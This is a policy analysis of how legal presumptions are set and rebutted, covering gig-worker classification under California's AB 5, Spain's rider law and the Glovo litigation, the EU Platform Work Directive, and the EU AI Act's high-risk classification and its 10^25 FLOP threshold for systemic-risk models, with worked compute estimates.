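The research comes from the Mercatus Center, which Reason's *California's Attack on Gig Work Predictably Drove Workers Out of Jobs* describes as a free-market think tank. Mercatus later acknowledged in *The Impact of ABC Tests on Labor Markets* that the 2024 study had no "causal estimates". Its newer study, which it describes as causal, covers nine states with ABC tests. A summary by Human Cloud, a freelance-work company, reports that self-employment fell by 6.43% and payroll employment by 4.73%. Palagashvili's 2024 presentation had reported that self-employment fell by only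 3.33% in the long run under ABC tests, and that result was not statistically significant.

There is a reasonable case that AB 5 reduced freelance work and a weaker one that it reduced overall employment. The finding that traditional employment did not rise is more awkward for the law's supporters, because the law was meant to turn contractors into employees. We can't infer much about app-based drivers from these findings, because Proposition 22 exempted them for most of the period after AB 5.

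### Glovo and Spain's rider law

Spain applied its presumption directly to platforms. In September 2020 its Supreme Court ruled that a rider for Glovo, a Barcelona-based delivery company, was an employee. The court reasoned in part that the essential asset in the business was Glovo's app, not the rider's phone or motorcycle (European Training Foundation, 2024). Unions, employers' associations and the government then negotiated the rider law, which presumes an employment relationship when a company uses a digital platform's algorithms to organise, direct and control deliveries (BOE, Spain's official gazette, 2021). The government issued the law as a decree in May 2021 and gave companies until 12 August to adapt (La Marea, *Un decreto ley aprueba lo que ya decían los tribunales*, 2021).

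Companies responded in different ways. Just Eat already employed its riders, and Deliveroo left Spain. Uber Eats complied at first, then returned to self-employed riders when it saw competitors undercutting it, according to the union statement *CCOO celebra la decisión judicial del TSJMU en relación al personal* (2026). The online magazine Social Europe reported that Glovo planned to hire only about 2,000 of its roughly 12,000 riders. Glovo changed the app so that the rest could log in without booking a time slot, refuse orders, adjust their price slightly and subcontract. Its lawyers believed that this extra autonomy would distinguish these riders from the one in the Supreme Court case.

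The penalties came slowly, and the early ones concerned Glovo's old operating model. In September 2022 the labour ministry fined Glovo €79 million for failing to make social security and other payments from 2018 to 2021, according to Competition Policy International. A second fine, of €56.7 million, followed in January 2023. Reuters' *Spain Fines Delivery Hero's Glovo Over Hiring* put the total at €205 million and the number of affected workers at up to 37,000. Glovo replied that the second fine referred to "an operating model that no longer exists in Spain" and that no inspector or court had yet assessed the new one.

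In December 2024 Glovo announced that it would employ its riders. The next day its chief executive, Óscar Pierre, was due in court as a suspect in a criminal investigation into violations of workers' rights, according to Libre Mercado's *El jefe de Glovo, a un paso de ser juzgado* (2026). Glovo gave "social peace" as its reason and maintained that the old system was legal. The timing suggests that the threat to an executive mattered, perhaps more than the fines. In September 2026 the investigating judge moved the case to the last stage before trial. He found that Glovo had kept the same working relationship with its riders after the 2020 ruling. He also found that when inspectors asked whether it had recognised them as employees, Glovo answered only that the original relationship no longer existed.

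A rough calculation shows why a company might hold out for so long. ABC News' *Drivers for Spanish food delivery app Glovo will become full-time employees* reported that Glovo's German owner, Delivery Hero, expected the switch to reduce its 2025 earnings by €100 million. At that rate, resisting from August 2021 to December 2024 saved around €330 million. In July 2025 the social security authorities demanded €450 million, and Delivery Hero put its possible Spanish liabilities at €520–860 million (Ara's *Delivery Hero questions Glovo's continued presence in Spain due to fines* (2025)). On these figures, Glovo could expect to save money by resisting if it thought its chance of having to pay in full was below about 38% (for a liability of €860 million) or 63% (for €520 million). Delivery Hero told investors that reclassification was "unlikely". Counting the market share that Glovo could gain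 by undercutting Just Eat would make holding out look even better.

Employment has given riders fixed salaries, paid leave and social protection, although *An incomplete double movement*, an 18-month case study of the Spanish reforms, describes the overall results as mixed. It can also lead to job cuts. In March 2026 Glovo proposed to dismiss up to 750 riders in 60 cities, arguing that salaried riders were hard to sustain in smaller places with fluctuating demand. It and the unions settled on 436 dismissals, out of about 21,000 couriers it employed directly or through subcontractors (Eurofound, 2026).

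### Courts that disagree

Spanish courts still disagree on Glovo's original argument that its riders are not employees. LegalToday's *El TSJ de Murcia confirma las altas en la Seguridad Social* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the regional high court in Murcia confirmed that 140 Glovo riders were employees for social security purposes. In November, El Derecho's *El TSJ de Extremadura declara que no existe relación laboral* reported the opposite result from the high court in Extremadura, which held that Glovo had rebutted the presumption. The Extremadura judges relied on documents and expert reports about Glovo's revised model, under which riders could refuse orders without penalty, connect whenever they liked, work for competitors and send substitutes, and no rating system affected which orders they got.

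If those findings are right, Glovo gave up some control, so its changes were more than relabelling. The investigating judge in Barcelona, however, concluded that riders had carried on under the same conditions. A presumption does not resolve this factual dispute, but it means that Glovo loses if a court is left in doubt.

US federal agencies decide whether their own AI is high-impact, but inspectors, social security officials, prosecutors and judges could all reject Glovo's classification of its riders. When outsiders can overrule a company, it has to put its effort into litigation, as in Spain, or into changing the law, as in California. Both routes are slow and favour wealthier companies, but they leave a public record of the evidence and the exemptions. Competitors can also sue, though Just Eat's unfair-competition claim against Glovo failed in Barcelona in July 2025, according to Eurofound's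 *All initiatives*.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted a similar presumption for all its members in October 2024, in the Platform Work Directive. A country must presume an employment relationship where there are "facts indicating direction and control" (quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive*), and the platform must then prove that there isn't one. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and the European Labour Authority (2025) cites a European Commission estimate that up to 5.5 million of them are probably misclassified.

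This trigger is much narrower than California's. Control is the main difference between an employee and a contractor, so a worker who can show enough of it to trigger the presumption may already have proved most of what an ordinary case requires. The directive leaves the meaning of control to national law, collective agreements and practice, taking EU case law into account. The burden would shift substantially in a country that accepts a few simple facts, such as the app setting the price, but very little in one that requires a detailed showing.

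Countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) met the deadline, according to an EUobserver survey reported in Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Spain missed the deadline despite its rider law, which covers only deliveries. In August it opened a consultation on extending the presumption to all digital platforms, including those for domestic work, according to RTVE's *Trabajo lanza una consulta pública para ampliar la aplicación* (2026).

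*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for implementing a directive on whistle-blowers late.

German food delivery also shows that a platform can avoid the presumption by getting its riders from a subcontractor, which employs them and takes on the duties of an employer. The riders are already employees, so presuming that they are adds nothing. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) requires governments to give workers hired through intermediaries the same protection as those hired directly, but largely lets governments choose how. Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, has suggested requiring platforms to employ their riders directly,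 and Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a ban on subcontracting. According to the union CCOO, the Murcia court has already ruled that Glovo cannot outsource its main activity in this way.

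## High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, presumes that an AI system intended for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring or lending, is high-risk. The company that develops the system, which the Act calls the provider, may decide without anyone's permission that its system is an exception, but it must write down its reasons and enter the system in an EU database. Authorities may overrule the provider later, much as courts or inspectors may overrule a platform's classification of its own workers.

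### The listed uses

A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products such as medical devices and toys, where other EU laws already require an outside safety assessment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections.

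Annex III lists only specific uses within each area as high-risk. Under employment, for instance, it lists systems for recruiting or selecting people, but generally not a system that explains company policies to new staff.

The presumption depends on the system's "intended purpose". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines this as the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider therefore has a lot of control over whether the presumption applies to it. It must classify the system before sale, when nobody has yet used it on real applicants or borrowers.

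The Act allows high-risk systems, but the provider must assess and reduce the risks, compile technical documentation, make human oversight possible, declare that the system meets the Act's requirements, and register it. An organisation that uses the system, called a deployer, has lighter duties, such as telling people about the AI and assigning competent staff to oversee it.

### The exit in Article 6(3)

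Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use from the high-risk class if it creates no "significant risk of harm" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence any decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions set out in the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate each condition.

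| Condition | A system that can leave | A system that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Labels visa documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flags contradictions in finished work | Checks a person's decision and offers a substantially different one |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review | Looks for inconsistencies in past benefit decisions | Does the same for hiring decisions but also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics |
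| It performs a preparatory task | Finds the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommends how to decide the claim |

The recruiter example does not qualify for the exemption because it involves profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work, finances or behaviour. A system with a use listed in Annex III that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets a condition for exemption, so the presumption is conclusive. Because much of Annex III concerns judgements about individuals, this rule probably rules out exemption for many of the products that providers would most like to exempt.

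The wording does not settle whether a provider could skip the four conditions and show instead that its system is harmless. The Commission's draft treats the conditions as exhaustive and rules out any separate assessment of risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) likewise interprets the draft as offering no general exemption for low-risk systems.

If a vendor's large trials showed that its candidate-ranking tool treats men and women alike and picks better workers than experienced recruiters do, the tool would still be high-risk on the Commission's reading, because it ranks people. An AI provider can leave the high-risk class only with evidence about the system's role in a decision, whereas a medical device maker can use safety evidence in a De Novo request to reach a lower class. An authority can check a system's role more easily than its safety. But this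 route out of the high-risk class gives providers no reason to run better safety tests, so that incentive has to come from the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

According to the draft, a system can also leave the high-risk category while still posing some risk. For example, software that copies CVs into a database performs a procedural task, but if it garbles foreign qualifications, recruiters searching the database may never find some good applicants.

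The Commission can still change the rules for everyone in response to safety evidence. It may add or modify a condition for exemption if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some Annex III systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete one if the evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. It can also add uses to Annex III or remove them. A single vendor has little incentive to pay for evidence that its system is safe, since its competitors would benefit equally.

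### The provider judges first

Before selling a system it considers exempt, the provider must document its assessment. According to the draft guidelines, the document should describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system falls under Annex III, which exemption condition it meets, and why it does not involve profiling. The provider must then register the system and hand over the assessment if an authority asks. Freshfields, a law firm, describes this as letting providers "self-declare" that a system is not high-risk. By contrast, a provider whose general-purpose model exceeds the Act's computing threshold must send any rebuttal to the Commission, which can reject it.

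The draft lets providers use the exemption from high-risk classification only if they "can demonstrate" that a condition applies. This puts the burden of persuasion on the provider, but authorities review the provider's case only if they choose to. Article 6 does not set a standard of proof.

Under Article 80, a national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules, must evaluate an exempted system if it has sufficient reason to think the system is actually high-risk. If the evaluation confirms this, the authority orders the provider to bring the system into compliance by a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if the authority finds that it misclassified the system to circumvent the Act. Article 99's general maximum fine for breaches of providers' duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized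 companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

A provider that misclassifies a system by honest mistake and corrects the error on time may pay little more than it would have spent complying from the start. To fine a provider for the misclassification itself, the authority has to establish why the provider got the classification wrong. The FDA has a similar problem when it wants to penalise late pediatric studies.

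Whether a provider gains by wrongly claiming the exemption depends heavily on how often authorities inspect, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose compliance costs €300,000, authorities check 5% of exempted systems, and a provider caught cheating must comply and pay a fine. Cheating then saves money unless the fine is at least €5.7 million, or €11.4 million if authorities can prove intent in only half the cases. A large company could face a fine of that size, but the maximum for a small company with a turnover of €20 million would be €600,000. Even if authorities could always prove intent, they would have to check a third of such companies to make cheating unprofitable. The calculation leaves out lost customers and lawsuits, which would make cheating less attractive.

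Providers can also dispute that the presumption applies by claiming that their system has no use listed in Annex III. The duties to document and register an exemption apply only to systems that fall under Annex III, so a provider that makes this claim does not have to record anything under these provisions. Making the claim therefore takes less work than rebutting the presumption and is harder for authorities to notice.

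### The dispute over registration

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. One would have ended the duty to register systems that providers had themselves exempted. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversee EU privacy law, objected, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, kept the duty in a simplified form.

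Registration gives authorities a list of the companies that have exempted themselves, so they know whose assessments to request. This is useful even when a public entry may seem pointless, as with a tool that schedules interviews. The Commission's proposal would have saved providers some paperwork but left authorities without that list, which is roughly the FDA's position with wellness software. The draft guidelines also encourage deployers to check the database before buying an exempted system.

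Entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. People subject to a police or asylum decision will therefore be unable to look up whether the provider exempted the software.

The amendments became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July. They entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the text. The regulation also postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

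Because the duties have been delayed, there is no data yet on how many providers will use the exemption, how many of their assessments authorities will reject, or whether the duties will make systems safer. Under the law's text, providers can sell first and defend their classification later, and they have more to gain from claiming a borderline exemption when inspections are rare. How often they will do so depends on the budgets and habits of authorities in 27 countries, which nobody can predict from the text.

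These duties may never apply to some older systems. The draft guidelines describe an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. As the American review of older drugs showed, exempting existing products could leave many that need checking unexamined.

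### How the Commission reads the exit

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk systems by 2 February 2026. It published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's article, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. None seems to have appeared by early December. The final version will not bind the courts, but authorities will probably use it as a starting point.

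The draft interprets the four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also prevents providers from avoiding high-risk classification by dividing a product into parts. If several components together materially influence a decision about a person, they count as one system, even if each would be exempt alone. The same applies to AI agents that carry out linked actions. A component can stay exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the high-risk decision.

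Adding a human reviewer does not lower a system's risk class either. According to the draft, a reviewer does not change the system's purpose, and high-risk systems already require human oversight. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. The American rule for federal agencies instead depends on whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision.

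The Commission's approach seems sensible for systems that handle many cases. In one of its examples, a system ranks jobseekers for caseworkers at an employment agency, who "may rely heavily on the system to manage large volumes of applications". They are formally free to disagree with any ranking but have little time to do so. If a nominal reviewer were enough for an exemption, almost any vendor could easily add one.

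The draft goes further for general-purpose systems, such as chatbots that can do many kinds of work. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising or examples promote them. The provider must describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all its materials.

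DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) says that the Commission's approach "effectively creates a presumption" against broadly marketed systems. This makes relabelling harder, because a provider can no longer advertise a chatbot to recruiters and disclaim recruitment in the small print. A provider can still avoid the presumption by removing recruitment from all its materials, without changing what the chatbot can do.

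An employer that uses a chatbot to sift CVs may become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. This closes a gap in responsibility, but it puts the burden on a party that knows much less about the model than its developer does. One of the main reasons for shifting a burden of proof is that the party who receives it has the information, and that reason does not apply here.

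### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs, gives each applicant a score out of 100 and shows the recruiter the top five. Annex III covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", so the presumption applies. The Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

The company then finds that none of the conditions fits. Scoring applicants is more than a narrow procedural task, because the draft excludes systems that attach a value to the information they sort. The recruiter has not assessed anyone yet, so there is no completed human activity to improve and no past decision to check for patterns. The score is also more than preparation, because it evaluates a particular applicant. Even if one of the conditions did fit, the software would still be high-risk, because using personal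 data to predict how suitable someone is for a job is profiling. The company has to accept the high-risk class or change the product.

| Version of the product | Result under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores applicants and shows the top five | High-risk | Evaluates and profiles people |
| Does the same, but the recruiter can override it | High-risk | A reviewer does not change the purpose |
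| Splits the reading and scoring between two linked modules | High-risk | The modules count as one system |
| Organises CV information in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt, with documentation and registration | Performs a limited task without evaluating applicants |
| Checks whether applicants are members of the bar | Exempt, with documentation and registration | Confirms a fact from an official register |
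| Helps applicants tailor their own CVs | Outside Annex III | The applicant controls it, outside the employer's selection process |

The company's best chance of an exemption is to sell the searchable database without the score. If it actually removes the score rather than just relabelling the product, recruiters have to read and compare the CVs themselves, and the main danger that Annex III addresses is gone.

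However, the boundary is less clear than it appears in the table. In another of the draft's examples, the Commission classes as high-risk a tool that searches CV databases and other sites using a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist. But a recruiter who searches the exempt database for people with five years' experience also gets a list, and if the results are sorted by relevance, the database is ranking applicants too. A vendor could call the feature "search" instead of "matching" and keep nearly the same function. An authority would have to examine how the results are ordered and how recruiters use them, which may not be obvious from the vendor's registration.

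The draft makes a similar distinction for job descriptions. Software that writes one from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, but software that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk. This seems reasonable because the choice of qualifications affects who can get the job.

### When the provider is unsure

Article 6 does not require companies to classify a system as high-risk when in doubt, but some compliance advisers recommend it, including Compliance Kit in *High-Risk AI under Annex III*. The draft's general principles make the provider responsible for the assessment and suggest that it take any doubts to the Commission's AI Act service desk or to the national authorities.

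Doubt counts against the provider in some ways. A vague description of a general-purpose system can bring high-risk uses into its intended purpose, and the four conditions for exemption are read narrowly. But a narrow reading affects only what the conditions mean, not who bears the burden of persuasion when the facts are unclear. For example, a provider and an authority might agree that ranking applicants is high-risk but disagree about whether a particular search tool ranks them. The requirement that the provider "can demonstrate" its exemption suggests that the provider should lose such a dispute, but this wording comes from non-binding guidance and no court has ruled on it.

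Classifying a doubtful system as high-risk may still be prudent for a company that can comply cheaply. But if every company did so, many harmless systems would be subject to the full set of duties, which is the needless restriction the exemption is meant to prevent.

### Objections from business

Businesses object that the high-risk class is too broad and that it is hard to know who is in it. DLA Piper notes that the draft may set "a high bar" for general-purpose providers, many of which advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. This is not a strong complaint from a provider that seeks customers in those markets, because it intends those uses. It is stronger from a provider that promotes no particular use but must still identify every high-risk use and exclude it across its manuals, contracts and advertising.

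Banks object that Annex III covers too much ordinary lending. The draft treats mortgages and general consumer loans as essential services, but not premium credit cards or special loans for leisure. Software that assesses an individual's creditworthiness for an essential service is high-risk. Annex III exempts fraud detection, but the Commission limits the exemption to systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud. Banks also point to an overlap with existing financial rules on their models, and DLA Piper reports that many still struggle to tell which of their older statistical tools count as AI.

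A provider must classify its system before anyone uses it, but whether the system materially influences decisions depends partly on how customers use it. A tool designed to organise applications may determine who gets an interview if an overworked recruiter reads only the first page of results. The provider can anticipate some of this by testing the product with customers, but it cannot fully control how they use it.

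In a July 2025 open letter, executives from more than 40 European companies, including ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the Act's timetable. The delay to December 2027 gave them much of what they wanted for Annex III systems. However, Paul Weiss points out that legislators dropped the Commission's plan to link the start date to the availability of technical standards, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready.

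Some evidence supports lobbyists' claims of uncertainty about which systems are high-risk. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, classified 106 AI systems from various business functions under a draft of the Act. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%, so the high-risk share of the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The systems were not randomly sampled, and the study predates the final wording of Article 6(3) and the Commission's examples, which should have settled some of the unclear cases. The figures also cannot serve as the base rate in the first section's threshold formula, because a system can be classified as high-risk and still be safe.

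### The opposite presumption

Under the Act, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The presumption applies only after a reference to the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal. A provider may meet the requirements in another way, but then it has to show that its method is good enough.

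This presumption can make compliance much cheaper. A legal duty to keep risks acceptable leaves a provider unsure how to comply, whereas a standard can specify the tests to run and the records to keep. It also means that a system presumed to be high-risk is not presumed to break the law. For recruitment and most other Annex III uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. It can therefore decide that its system is high-risk, apply the standard, and declare that the system complies before any authority has examined it.

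The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, but the standards bodies missed both that date and an extension to August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in an October 2026 update, reports that the first standard appeared that month and the rest were still in development. The first standard covers quality management, which concerns how a provider organises its work. A provider could follow it and still sell a CV-screening tool that ranks applicants unfairly, so the standards on risk management and other technical requirements will matter more to the people these systems assess.

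## The EU computing threshold for models with systemic risk

The AI Act classifies hiring and lending systems by their intended purpose. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have no single purpose, so the Act uses a computing threshold for them. Under Article 51(2), it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act classifies a model that has them as a model "with systemic risk", meaning that it could do large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights across the EU.

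Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 of the amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against cyberattacks. It can release the model without waiting for approval. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is the same as the general maximum for high-risk systems.

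### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) expect providers to estimate the total training computation before the main training run starts, because they have to reserve the computers in advance. A provider may therefore have to notify the Commission before there is a finished model to test.

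With its notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. It can try to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, using benchmark results or forecasts based on smaller models. It can also concede that the model has these capabilities but argue that its "specific characteristics" prevent systemic risk. The Commission does not accept safeguards as support for this second argument, because it considers that the risk remains and the provider must keep managing it. It is hard to imagine a model for which this argument would succeed, since the model would have to be as capable as the best available and harmless even without safeguards.

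The provider bears the burden of persuasion, because Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject the provider's arguments if it "was not able to demonstrate" that its model poses no systemic risk. The guidelines also give the provider "the burden of adducing evidence", which sounds like a burden of production. The standard of proof is less clear. Under the guidelines, the provider needs arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Calling something into question is easier than disproving it, but "manifestly" suggests that a modest doubt is not enough.

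Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. The systemic-risk duties apply in the meantime, so a provider cannot delay them by filing a weak case. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Act also lets providers request later reassessment, but only if the Commission itself designated their model as posing systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. They can make the request after six months if they have new, objective and detailed reasons, and again six months after a refusal. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose model crossed the computing threshold. That provider may have had to argue its case from forecasts, and if the finished model turns out much weaker than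 expected, the best evidence becomes available only after the case has been decided. The Commission could presumably still consider that evidence, but the article does not require it to.

A provider whose model is slightly above the threshold also has a better case for exemption as the leading models improve, because the guidelines say that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of capability. This fits the legal definition but not the purpose of preventing harm, since a model that could help someone plan a cyberattack in 2025 can still do so after competitors release better ones.

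The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. The list cannot show how well the rebuttal procedure works, because it would omit models whose providers successfully rebutted the presumption and would not mark those whose providers tried and failed. The FDA's published counts of pediatric waivers, broken down by ground, are much more informative.

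### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of training computation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 arises because each parameter takes about two operations per token to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens,

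6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25,

which is above the threshold. The same model would cross it after about 8.3 trillion tokens.

A provider can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the guidelines' examples uses a chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would take about six weeks to train the 200-billion-parameter model.

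The guidelines allow a provider's estimate of training compute to be off by 30% in either direction. This model's true figure would then be between about 1.3 × 10^25 and 2.3 × 10^25 floating-point operations, so it would still be classified as above the 10^25 threshold. But a provider that reported 8 × 10^24 could have exceeded the threshold by using 1.04 × 10^25.

The formula covers only the training run it is applied to, but the Act counts all computation used to make the model more capable before release.

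| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Any training that changes the model's parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters the provider merges into this one | Training the larger "parent" model from which this one is distilled |
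| | Experiments that help only by teaching researchers something |

Later training stages can push a model over the threshold. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum post, estimates that the computation used for this stage almost equaled that of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, for xAI's Grok 4 and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5. A model with 6 × 10^24 operations of pretraining and the same amount of reinforcement learning would total 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, although pretraining alone would leave it well below. A provider cannot avoid the combined total by releasing the stages as separate versions, because the guidelines treat everything it does after the main training run begins as work on the same model.

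### When another company modifies the model

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. For the 1.8 × 10^25 model, that means more than 6 × 10^24 operations, equivalent to training it on another 5 trillion tokens. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, it uses a third of the threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that exceeds the limit for a model with systemic risk takes on the systemic-risk duties, and the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities.

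The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently be this large. The test is also a poor guide to danger, because fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing harmful requests with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it originally.

It also leaves a small gap near the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.15 × 10^25, but neither company has to notify, because the first stayed below the threshold and the second added less than a third. The Commission could still designate the model, and there is no gap if the second company was working on the first one's behalf.

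### Capable models below the threshold

Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a larger parent. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens of private training data for a student. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds up to 2 × 10^24 operations. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens, including the synthetic ones, takes another 2.7 × 10^24. The student's total of 4.7 × 10^24 is less than half the threshold, because the 1.8 × 10^25 operations used to train its parent do not count. Students usually perform somewhat worse than their parents, but they can be much better than models of the same size trained without distillation.

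Other models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, a third of the threshold, yet its developer reported results comparable to those of leading American models.

A model can also do more computation when it answers a question, for instance by first writing out a long chain of reasoning, and this computation does not count as training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on several measures around when companies increased the computation models used to answer questions, used more reinforcement learning and introduced reasoning models. These changes came within a few months of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

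Better data and methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public datasets and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they imply a gain of about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year. If that rate continued, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 1.5 × 10^24 in three years. However, the experiments used at most a millionth of the threshold amount, and Patel and Han suspect that cleaner data matters less for large models.

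Most of these savings are efficiency gains that companies would pursue without any law, because computing is expensive. A company evades the threshold when it makes choices that make sense only because the threshold exists. It might publish synthetic data solely to keep it out of the count, report the lowest figure the error margin allows, or arrange for a nominally independent company to do the last stage of training. Audits can catch some of this, but they don't address an honest company that has learned to train a powerful model with less computing than the threshold. To cover such a model, the Commission has to change the threshold or designate the model. Article 51(3) requires it to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the figure was still 10^25 after the July 2026 amendments.

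### What falling loss says about computation

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis of the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

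If OpenAI achieved this by using more computation, the threshold still identifies its better models. If it used computation more efficiently, models below the threshold could soon be much more capable than before. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers efficiency a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research along with more computation. Both explanations are probably partly right.

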